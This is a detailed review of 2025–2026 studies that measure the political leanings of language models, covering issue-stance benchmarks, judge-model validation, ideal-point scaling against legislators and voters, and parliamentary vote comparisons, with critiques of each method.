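After the main experiment, the paper's lead author labelled another 900 answers, 90 from each of the ten models under test. Llama recognised 121 of the 157 neutral texts and mislabelled 35 one-sided texts as neutral, so its total of 156 was almost correct. On the earlier 500 answers, it had counted 65 neutral texts instead of 93. A judge can therefore report the right share of neutral text in one collection and understate it by nearly a third in another. Only one person labelled the 900 answers, so the labels don't measure how often people would disagree.

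### What counts as a persistent stance

Röttger and colleagues define issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue. In practice, they look for issues on which at least half of a model's answers have the same label when the framing is neutral. These are the results for the largest model in each of the six families they tested:

| Model | Mainly pro | Mainly neutral | Mainly con | No clear tendency |
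|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 53 |
| Grok 3 mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 32 |

GPT-4o mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues. It tended to be neutral on 69 of them and to take a side on the other 111. Even if those 111 include all 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, it usually took a side on at least 86 other issues without being told to. Forced-choice questionnaires are therefore not the only reason that models appear to take sides.

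Requiring a single label to cover at least half the answers probably undercounts the issues on which a model has a clear tendency. Suppose 45 percent of the answers are "only pro", 45 percent "mostly pro" and 10 percent neutral. Although 90 percent of the answers favour the issue, it counts as having no clear tendency because no label reaches half. Röttger and colleagues report that the tendencies look stronger once they merge "only" with "mostly".

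GPT-4o mini was most consistently neutral on subjects such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", and most consistently positive about subjects such as "the reduction of carbon emissions" and "the use of gender-inclusive language". Part of this contrast could come from the wording of the issues rather than their politics, since "ethics" and "impact" prompt a discussion of both sides, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal. Wording can't explain all of it, because all the models leaned against the death penalty even though that issue also begins with "the ethics of".

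The positive and negative framings tested whether users could get a different stance by asking for it, and usually they could. GPT-4o mini wrote mainly in favour of 167 issues when the prompt called them good, and mainly against 197 when the prompt called them bad. But on 77 of the positively framed issues, most of its texts still mentioned drawbacks the user hadn't asked about. Across all the models, the more often a model wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of -0.58).

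The ten models behaved very similarly. Röttger and colleagues compared their label distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For every pair of models, the average divergence across all issues was below 0.03. The two issues with the largest differences both concerned Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies, often wrote positively about China's political system and almost never negatively, while the other models were more critical.

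The researchers compared these stances with those of each party's voters, using data from iSideWith, a website where millions of volunteers answer political questions. Twenty of its yes-or-no questions matched issues in *IssueBench*. The score for voters is the share in favour minus the share against, and the score for a model is the share of pro texts minus the share of con texts. On average, the six models in the table were 0.27 points from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican ones, and they were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. On some issues the models took a stronger stance than either party's voters. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at -0.04, while the models scored between -0.51 and -0.47.

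In this comparison, voters had to say yes or no, but models could write a neutral text, which counts as zero. A model that was always neutral would seem closer to whichever party's voters were more divided. On same-sex marriage that would be the Republicans, who scored -0.24, against +0.88 or +0.96 for Democrats (the paper gives both figures). The real models scored between +0.91 and +0.95 on that issue, so neutral writing does not explain their closeness to Democrats there. But the 20 issues are fewer than a tenth of the full list, and iSideWith's users chose to take part, so the averages may not hold for American politics as a whole.

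### Prompts that contain a proposal

The models in *IssueBench* date from 2024 and 2025. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* applied the same method to newer ones before Sweden's election in September 2026. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology took 97 policy proposals from three popular Swedish voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They translated 77 of the *IssueBench* templates into Swedish. Combining the proposals and templates with three framings and six models produced 148,302 texts.

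With neutral framing, the version of GPT behind ChatGPT wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 did so on 9, and wrote mainly "only pro" texts on 50. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral fell in between. No model wrote mainly against any proposal.

That last result reflects the prompts more than Swedish politics. The neutral prompts in the earlier study named a subject, whereas these contained the proposal itself. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that follows the instruction will write in favour.

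The answers about gender law suggest that this happened often. Two of the proposals were to introduce a third legal gender, which the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats strongly oppose, and to repeal the Gender Recognition Act, which both parties strongly support. On a scale from -2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the third gender and +0.79 on the repeal, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent political position. Grok scored -0.46 and +1.92, which is the conservative side both times.

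Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores, because every model received the same prompts. Grok also stood out on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 while the other models averaged -0.03.

The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions on each proposal the voting guides give as -2, -1, +1 or +2. They measured the distance between each model and each party as the average gap between their positions on the 97 proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points. But the Centre Party was less than 0.001 points further from GPT than the Social Democrats were, and the conservative Moderates were about 0.002 points further from Grok. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correction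 for the number of comparisons.

These distances do not establish the headline claim of Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). A model that wrote only neutral texts would score zero on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, which must be between 1 and 2. All 48 distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92, which is compatible with centrist models, but also with models that are neutral on some proposals and argue for whatever the prompt suggests on the rest. The paper itself concludes only that no model clearly prefers a party.

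### The same issues in two languages

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested whether a model's stance depends on the language of the request. They collected 13,374 news articles, grouped them by subject and chose 60 issues, 30 concerning China from American news and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese news. With 100 templates, three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Subtracting the share of con texts from the share of pro texts gives these scores:

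| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | -0.22 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | -0.28 | -0.11 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -0.18 | +0.23 | -0.06 | -0.14 |
| Qwen 3 | -0.14 | +0.28 | -0.06 | -0.16 |

All four models wrote more favourably about the China issues in Chinese than in English, and three of them went from a negative stance overall in English to a positive one in Chinese. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, GPT-4o mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the texts, is unlikely to have created the difference between languages. Lim and Röttger compared its classifications with human labels on 250 texts in each language and found it about equally accurate in both (a macro F1 of 0.81 in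 English and 0.80 in Chinese).

The scores on the US issues are harder to interpret, because a pro text isn't always favourable to the United States. The issues on which GPT-4o mini and Llama changed most between languages include the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the US, so the rise in their scores in Chinese could come partly from support for China. To measure favourability towards a country, the researchers would have to code the direction of each issue separately, as with left and right.

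Overall, the label distributions differed slightly more between languages than between American and Chinese models, with average divergences of 0.066 and 0.056. On many US issues, however, the model's origin mattered more. Two models from each country are too few to show whether the differences between American and Chinese models come from the country, the companies or their training data.

### Politicians' posts and role-play

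The prompts in these studies name an issue in a few words, while *Whose Side Are You On?*, from November 2026, uses politicians' posts on the social network X. The researchers gathered 108,125 posts, discarded reposts, greetings and posts with links or mentions, and had a language model remove uncontroversial ones. For each country, they sorted the ruling bloc's and the opposition's remaining posts separately into 100 groups each by meaning, then took one post from each group so that a politician's favourite subject wouldn't dominate. The benchmark, WorldPOLL, has 4,600 posts from 23 countries, all in English or machine-translated into it.

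Each model responds to a post in seven ways. It answers five multiple-choice questions, such as whether it agrees with the post or supports its viewpoint. It also writes a reply and a comment to go with a repost, and a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, labels each as support, oppose, neutral or not sure. The instructions for both written answers require a clear opinion, so the model can choose its words but can't easily stay neutral.

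The researchers keep a stance only if at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agree and none takes the opposite side. They then drop the case if the multiple-choice, reply and comment formats contradict one another, or if no two formats give the same stance. In a test of 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B, 1,460 passed the multiple-choice stage, but only 714 of those had the same stance in all three formats.

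Some clear patterns remain after this filter. GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling bloc and opposed 17, while it supported 42 from the Russian opposition and opposed 2. Most models also favoured posts by American Democrats over posts by Republicans. The filter can't remove a model's general tendency to agree, though. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any bloc. Support for a post also doesn't always mean support for its author's politics, since a model might support a post that condemns political violence no matter who wrote it.

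To find out why the formats disagree, two people read 30 conflicting cases containing 90 responses. They found only 3 errors by the judge. In 22 responses the model agreed or disagreed weakly or with hedging, in 10 it addressed a side issue, and in 7 it reacted to a person, group or country instead of the policy. In this sample, the judge caused much less of the inconsistency than the posts and responses did.

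*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) moves further from single questions by placing models in 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime falls, but the character receives a warning for a minor offence. Finally, the police interrogate the character because of a false match. At each stage, the model writes the character's private thoughts and a public response.

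Khetan and Khetan have three judge models rate every answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five traits, including egalitarianism, count as left-wing, and the other five, including respect for tradition, count as right-wing. They subtract 10 from each rating, multiply it by a weight that is positive for the left-wing traits and negative for the right-wing ones, and add up the results. The total runs from -100 for the far right to +100 for the far left.

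The judges also rated how firmly each answer committed to a stance, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 when the models answered a direct political question and 4.47 during the role-play. Political scores changed much less, by an average of 0.61 points between the opening stage and the last. Pressure seems to have made the models more definite without moving them much to the left or right. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's tendencies from those of the character it plays.

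Seven of the eight models scored on the left, between about 25 and 39. Grok was to the right of the others, but the paper variously gives its overall score as -7.8, -17.8 and -22.7. The paper reports a significance test only for -7.8, which was not significantly different from zero.

Even the left-leaning scores need a correction. A deliberately balanced text that Khetan and Khetan gave the judges as a check averaged +15.5. The scoring formula alone could explain this, because it counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait with a weight of 0.875 and "moral certainty" as a right-wing trait with a weight of -1. Suppose a carefully balanced text gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else. Its score is 8 × 0.875 + (-6) × (-1) = 13. If +15.5 is the true neutral point, the seven models lean left by roughly 9 to 23 points instead of 25 to 39. One control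 text is enough to show that the neutral point isn't zero, but not to locate it precisely.

### How to check a judge model

A judge that leans left or right may be more likely to classify texts from its own side as neutral. The risk is greatest when the judge is one of the models being tested or is closely related to one. Llama 3.1 70B was both judge and test subject in *IssueBench*, as were Claude and Grok in *PoliticsBench*. In the Swedish study, one Gemini model judged another.

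Researchers usually check a judge model by having an unrelated model label the same texts. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge and tested no other Anthropic model. The researchers then rescored everything with GLM-4.7, from a different developer, and the ranking of the models and the main conclusions held up. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three judges, one each from China, the European Union and the United States. They agreed least about the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese judge, a DeepSeek model, differed most from the other two. An average over all topics could easily hide such disagreement, so researchers should report agreement between judges for each topic.

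Judges with different political leans can still make the same errors. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* gave the balanced text very similar scores, even though one seemed left-leaning, one right-leaning and one in between. Only a comparison with people, or with texts whose stance is known in advance, can reveal a shared error.

Such comparisons vary a lot in strength. *Whose Side Are You On?* checked its judge on 35 replies and 35 comments, and the judge labelled 31 of the replies and 28 of the comments correctly. With a sample that small, the true accuracy on comments could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 90 percent. The Swedish researchers had prepared 540 texts for two human coders but released their results before the coding was finished. Even 500 labelled texts would provide only two or three for each of 212 issues. A judge could consistently misread one issue and still have a good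 overall score.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score from three judges with the average score from three people on 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.63. That suggests the judges broadly follow the human ratings, but the correlation would be the same if the judges placed every text one point too far to the left. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference between the judges' scores and the human ones.

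The judge's instructions can bias its labels, particularly if they include sample answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), judges accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. Examples that were mostly acceptances raised the judges' acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above that of people, but examples skewed equally far towards rejection had no such effect. The same may not happen with political texts, but this is easy to test by changing the mix of examples and labelling the texts again.

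Another common error is to mistake the subject or tone of a text for its stance. An article about carbon emissions may be negative in every sentence and still be an argument for reducing them. The *IssueBench* judge has some protection against this error because its instructions define the pro and con positions on each issue. A good test is to write texts whose tone and stance conflict and see which one the judge follows. Names can also mislead a judge. *Poli-Bias* hid the names of the countries from its judge and found that the scores hardly changed, so the judge can't have been relying on the names much.

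A judge should give an average score of zero to texts that people consider neutral. If the average is b instead, and a share N of a model's answers are neutral, these errors alone shift the model's stance score by N × b. In the 900 answers from *IssueBench*, the judge labelled 22 neutral texts as pro, 12 as con and 2 as refusals, so b is (22 - 12) / 155, or about +0.06. For a model that is neutral 60 percent of the time, the error is only about 0.04. A judge that labelled a third of the neutral texts left-wing and none right-wing would shift the same model's score by -0.20, enough to make a balanced model appear to lean left.

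A judge can't separate refusals from neutral answers unless it has a separate label for each. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) gives its judges a single label for narratives that are neutral, apply equally to both options or say there is too little information to choose. *PoliticsBench* scores both refusals and answers without a stance as zero on its commitment scale, and WorldPOLL's judge has no refusal label. Recognising refusals seems easy with a separate label, as the *IssueBench* judge recognised 88 of the 91 refusals in its two human-labelled samples. *Poli-Bias* also distinguishes partial refusals from full ones, which helps when a model declines to give an opinion but then describes the arguments.

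An answer can be missing because the model reached the length limit, rather than because it refused or was neutral. In the Swedish study, 1,952 answers were blank, 1,720 of them from DeepSeek. Nearly all of DeepSeek's blanks had hit the limit, which the researchers noticed only in a later audit. They excluded the blank answers but kept texts that the limit had cut off partway. If an essay's counterarguments come at the end, the truncated version would look more one-sided than the complete essay, so truncated texts need a separate label or the limit needs to be higher.

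## Comparison with voters, parties and legislators

A stance score of -0.30 is hard to interpret without comparing it with people's scores. A model with that score is slightly to the right of the American public if the average American would score -0.35 on the same questions, but well to the left if the average American would score +0.10. The comparison also corrects for some of the slant in a set of questions, since wording that makes the left-wing answer more attractive should move people as well as models. It doesn't correct for all of it, because models can react to wording more strongly than people do.

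OpinionQA compares language models with people one question at a time, without placing either on a scale. Political scientists who study legislatures have an older method that places everyone on a common scale, and researchers have begun to use it on language models.

### Estimating an ideal point

An ideal point is a position on a scale inferred from a pattern of votes or answers. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the method for legislators in 1985. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) explains that the method applies item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams. A bill that everybody supports provides little information about any legislator's position, just as an exam question that everybody gets right provides little information about a student's ability.

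*Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) sets out the reasoning behind the method. Each bill offers two outcomes, one if it passes and one if it fails, and a legislator tends to vote for whichever outcome is closer to their own position. Some randomness remains, so the result is a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^-(m + dθ))

Here θ is the legislator's ideal point, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. The other two numbers belong to the bill. The approval parameter, m, sets how likely somebody at zero is to support it. The discrimination parameter, d, sets how sharply the vote separates left from right, and its sign shows which side is in favour. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) calls this the two-parameter logistic model. These are the probabilities of a yes vote on three invented bills:

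| Bill | m | d | Legislator at -1 | Legislator at 0 | Legislator at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 0 | 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Naming a post office | 3 | 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Higher welfare payments | 1 | -2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

Suppose somebody votes yes on all three. Multiplying down each column gives the probability of that pattern, which is 11 percent for a legislator at -1, 35 percent at 0 and 23 percent at +1. Zero is therefore the best of the three estimates, and the post office vote has almost no influence on it. The method has a weakness when the voter is a language model, because a model that approves whatever it reads can look like a centrist.

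Nobody knows m and d in advance, so a program estimates them together with the legislators' positions, adjusting both until the predicted votes fit the real ones as well as possible. The votes alone don't show which end of the scale is the left, so researchers usually fix the positions of one or two well-known people. A single scale never explains every vote. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* gives the example of a bill on which the standard method got 31 of 408 votes wrong.

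W-NOMINATE, a program developed from Poole and Rosenthal's work, places legislators and the two possible outcomes of each bill on a map, usually with two dimensions. It positions them so that legislators mostly vote for the nearer outcome, which puts those who often vote together close to one another.

Principal component analysis is simpler and doesn't model individual votes. It finds the weighted sum of answers on which respondents differ most. If people who support gun control usually support abortion rights too, both questions get large weights, and the sum separates those people from their opponents. Neither method defines left and right, so researchers name the scale once they see who ends up at each end.

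### Congress, the Supreme Court and the public

In the 2026 revision of their study, Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with three groups of Americans. For each comparison, they told the model to pretend to be a member of the group and choose from a short list of answers.

| Reference group | Material | Role in the prompt | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 votes on bills since 2007 | Member of the House of Representatives | W-NOMINATE |
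| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases, 2006 to 2026 | Justice ruling on the case | Item response model with one dimension |
| 60,000 voters | 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study | Voter answering a survey | Principal component analysis |

The models looked moderate compared with members of Congress. Their scores on the main dimension spanned most of the gap between the two parties and were to the left of the typical Republican's. The paper also describes the models as liberal on a second dimension, which political scientists associate with civil rights. But it treats high values on that dimension as conservative and places most models above the Republicans, so it is unclear whether the models are liberal or conservative on it.

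On the Supreme Court scale, every model was to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and the retired Anthony Kennedy, and a few were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. The researchers fixed the ends of the scale with Antonin Scalia on the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the left, then estimated the positions of 16 justices and 40 models together. The models therefore outnumbered the justices, who were meant to define the scale, and 305 of the cases had no individual votes by justices. As a result, disagreements among the models could have shaped the scale as much as disagreements among the justices did. Fitting the scale to the justices alone and adding the models afterwards would avoid this.

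The models' lean was clearest in the comparison with voters. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about -3, and every model had a negative score. Even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. This scale captures just 32 percent of the variation in people's answers, so two respondents with the same score can disagree about a lot. The same researchers' analysis of individual issues shows that models with the same score can also disagree about a lot.

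The order of the models also changed between scales. The table shows the models the paper names at the ends of each range. A dash means the paper doesn't name the model.

| Model | Against Congress | Against justices | Against voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | Most conservative | Most conservative | Most liberal |
| Nemotron 3 120B | – | Most conservative | Most liberal |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Most conservative | Most conservative | – |
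| Phi 3.5 MoE | Most liberal | – | Most conservative |
| Calme 3.3 3B | Most liberal | Most liberal | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Most liberal | Most liberal | – |

"Most conservative" here means only more conservative than the other models. The models ranked in a similar order on the bills and the court cases, but the survey reversed the order of at least three models. Whether GLM 5 Turbo ranks as more conservative than Phi 3.5 MoE depends on whether the comparison uses the congressional bills or the voter survey.

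### Why models change places

Unusable answers probably explain part of GLM 5 Turbo's reversal. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the voter survey with five other wordings. When they replaced "pretend" with verbs such as "imagine", GLM gave comparable support-or-oppose answers to only 19 percent of the questions, and when they gave it no role, it gave none. Its scores on single topics also look odd. On government spending, GLM scores -1.23, while 29 of 39 models score exactly -0.24, which suggests that those 29 all gave the same answers, probably the liberal ones. If -0.24 is the score for answering every question liberally, no set of valid answers would put GLM so much further left, and the way the analysis handles missing answers is a likelier cause. Nemotron 3 120B, which also moved to the opposite end of the scale, had many unusable answers too.

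This doesn't explain Phi 3.5 MoE, which gave comparable answers to 89 percent of the questions under the new verbs. Its position relative to Congress may be less reliable, because its votes on bills depended somewhat on the order of the options. The problem was far worse for Llama 3.2 1B, whose votes on bills agreed with each other no more than chance would predict when the researchers shuffled the options. W-NOMINATE still placed it at the liberal end, while a simpler count covering only one Congress's bills made it one of the two most Republican models. Both results probably reflect the model choosing options by their place in the list.

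Most of the models were steadier than this. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the original answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. For the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every wording, kappa averaged 0.77 with the new verbs and 0.72 when the prompt gave no role. Addressing the model "as an LLM" lowered the average to 0.62 and caused more refusals. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb, which seems too strong, because at a kappa of 0.7 a model that supports half of the proposals changes its answer on about 15 percent of the questions, or 7 of 46.

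Role-play therefore can't account for most models' positions among voters. But the wording tests covered only the survey, and pretending to be a legislator may affect votes more than pretending to be a voter affects opinions. Researchers could test this by having a model vote on bills as an ordinary citizen and answer the survey as a member of Congress.

Missing context is a plausible reason why the survey differs from the other two comparisons. The political sides are obvious in a survey question such as whether to ban assault rifles, but Aldahoul and colleagues point out that they are often unclear from a description of a bill or court case. They conclude that models' votes scatter between the parties. Their figures show this for the court cases, where the typical model split about 55 to 45 between the two blocs' positions. On bills the split works out at about 79 to 21, which the paper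 describes as even although it is not. Scattered votes pull an ideal point towards the middle, so some of the models' moderation relative to the justices may be noise.

A habit of voting yes could also distort the results on bills, as in the invented example. It doesn't explain the results on court cases well, because models mostly chose between "Side A" and "Side B" there. GLM and Llama 3.2 1B were still at the same ends as in Congress. The paper's tables don't list how often each model voted yes. An easy check would be to add artificial voters who always vote yes, always vote no or always pick the first option, and see where the program puts them.

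Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar tendency in Switzerland, but in the opposite direction. He first gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. He fitted the scale to the politicians' answers alone. The models clustered tightly to the left of the average member and generally agreed more with left-wing parties than right-wing ones.

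Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums. He excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98 percent of the time, leaving eight. On average, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, and agreement with the centre-right FDP by only 6. Five of the eight now agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Part of the drop comes from replacing four possible answers with two, as Barmettler notes, but that can't easily explain why agreement with the left fell so much more.

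Two of the models rarely voted yes, Grok on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative vote. A model that votes no this often agrees most with whichever party recommends a no vote most often, whatever that party's politics.

Barmettler interprets the shift to the centre as a difference between abstract questions and concrete decisions. But the design can't isolate that difference, because the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary. The models may also have remembered some of the results. The prompts gave the date of each vote, and GPT-5.4 sided with the winners on 47 of the 48. Tests that use past votes in Congress or Supreme Court decisions carry the same risk.

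### Before and after instruction tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues used the voter scale to test when in training the lean appears. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it on sample answers and human preferences. The researchers gave the survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first.

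All three models moved left after tuning. On the 2022 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B moved by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. The tuned versions ended up around -2.75, near the average strong Democrat at -3.06. The shifts were similar on the 2024 questions, at 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points in the same order.

The paper concludes that the lean comes from tuning rather than the original training text. That fits Qwen and Falcon better than Llama. Llama's base version already scored -1.73 on the 2022 questions, more than 60 percent of its distance from zero after tuning.

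Base models are also hard to survey, because they often ignore the question. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. The other three gave mostly the same answers in both orders, so they were not choosing at random, but they could still have been responding to a familiar phrase in the question rather than to the policy. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that base models were near the centre on political quizzes but leaned slightly left in the text they wrote, and he suggests that incoherent answers may hide a lean. The evidence that tuning moves models left is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start in the centre.

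### Votes in three parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) compared models with European parties. They collected motions, which are formal proposals asking a government to act or stating a view.

| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
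| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

When researchers use all the motions from a period, politicians choose the issues instead of the researchers. A motion usually begins with reasons for supporting it, so Chen, Burakowski and colleagues kept only the part that proposes an action. The model then had to answer "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option for the Spanish motions. The researchers coded a party's vote in favour as 1 and a vote against as -1. The Spanish records list the votes of individual members, so the researchers used the majority vote within each party.

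To turn votes into positions, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on two scales. One runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the other from green, alternative and libertarian values to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. The researchers then fitted a partial least squares regression to predict a party's two ratings from its votes. This method finds combinations of motions on which the parties' votes vary together with the experts' ratings. Principal component analysis would instead find the combinations on which parties differ most, even if these only separated the government from the opposition.

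The researchers tested the formula by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its ratings from the others. The votes accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the variation in the ratings. They then applied the same formula to the models' votes. The test shows that the formula works for parties, which number only 9 to 15 in each country and vote in disciplined, familiar patterns. The formula may not work for a model whose pattern of votes resembles no party's.

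In Norway the models were near the centre-left and left-wing parties, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre. In the Netherlands they voted most often with left-wing and progressive parties such as the Socialist Party and GroenLinks-PvdA, but the formula placed them at about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where the progressive parties are at 1 to 2. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a regression tends to give middling predictions for an inconsistent voter.

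A tendency to vote yes could also inflate a model's agreement with left-wing parties if those parties support more motions. Suppose one party supports 80 percent of all motions and another supports 40 percent. A model that votes for every motion will agree with the first party 80 percent of the time and with the second 40 percent, even if it has no political leaning. Anyone using these benchmarks should therefore compare each model with a simulated voter that votes at random but says yes equally often.

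Chen, Burakowski and colleagues also measured certainty. They divided the probability of the more likely answer by the combined probability of "for" and "against", which gives a number from 0.5 to 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini nearly always scored close to 1, while Llama 2 scored much lower. A model that supports every motion can also score close to 1 each time, so a high score doesn't mean that a vote reflects a political stance.

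The researchers reworded the prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". Smaller models changed some votes and the two GPT models changed very few, but the overall pattern stayed the same. All the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing current chatbots.

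### What a party's name changes

The same study tested whether a model's vote depends on who proposed the motion. The researchers presented each motion under every party's name in turn, regardless of who had written it. Their Entity Bias Index is the percentage of motions a model supports when they carry a party's name, minus the percentage it supports with no name. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 anonymous motions and 540 of the same motions under one party's name, the index is -6. Because this is a net figure, it could mean that 60 votes changed from yes to no, or that 160 changed to no and 100 to yes, so the researchers also show increases and decreases separately.

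Models were generally less likely to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party. The parties affected most consistently included the PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini's support fell sharply for motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries. Left-wing names increased support, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

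Some models shifted in the same direction whichever party was named. Mistral 7B became less favourable to motions from nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 became more favourable to motions from every Spanish one. Subtracting a model's average index across all parties from its index for one party shows whether it treats that party differently from the rest. A model with -12 for one party and -10 on average has a party-specific effect of only -2.

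A clear effect of this kind could arise because the model penalises the party itself, or because it uses the party's name to infer the purpose of a vague motion. A call to "review asylum procedures" probably has a different purpose when it comes from the PVV than when it comes from GroenLinks-PvdA. Testing only motions with precise contents, such as a fixed sum of money for a named programme, would help to separate the two explanations.

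*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament voted. Telling the models each member's political group improved predictions for most groups, especially those far from the centre. For the liberal Renew group, where GPT-4o was already 88.5 percent accurate, the improvement was only about 1.4 points.

Such accuracy measures knowledge more than stance, and it depends on the set-up. That study found that models predicted the far right better than the far left. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), where models played individual members, predictions were best for the centre-left and the liberals and poor at both ends of the political spectrum. A model may predict a party's votes badly because it disagrees with the party, because it knows little about the party,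 or because the party's members often vote differently from one another.

### The language of legislators

Rozado compared models with politicians by vocabulary rather than votes, in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He took speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 and found the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party. The Democratic phrases included "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". He then had models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and measured whether the models used these phrases more like Democrats or Republicans.

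All 20 chatbots were closer to the Democrats. Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated well (0.80) with ratings of the outlets' politics by AllSides, an American media-rating company. The design's advantage is that the model writes freely and never has to choose a side.

However, the measure's zero point is uncertain. Rozado also tested a model that he had trained to be right-wing, and its language was only slightly closer to the Republicans'. He says this could be because the Democrats' phrases are more common in everyday English. If so, a politically balanced text would look Democratic. Phrases also show what a text is about more reliably than which side it takes, since even an article against raising the minimum wage has to mention the minimum wage.

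### What these comparisons can't show

Few people ask a chatbot how it would vote on a bill, so Aldahoul and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary use. They took political questions that Americans had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three judge models classified the original and new answers to 883 questions. At least 64 percent of every model's answers were neutral, and the share was above 76 percent for three of the five newer models. Every model's answers leaned left more often than right. The gap was 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3.

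This supports the direction of the survey results but not their size. A forced vote turns a slight preference into a full yes or no, so a model that scores close to strong Democrats on the voter scale may still write mostly balanced answers. The judges also agreed with each other only moderately (average kappa 0.38). There is no equivalent set of answers from the public, so a typical voter's position on this measure is unknown.

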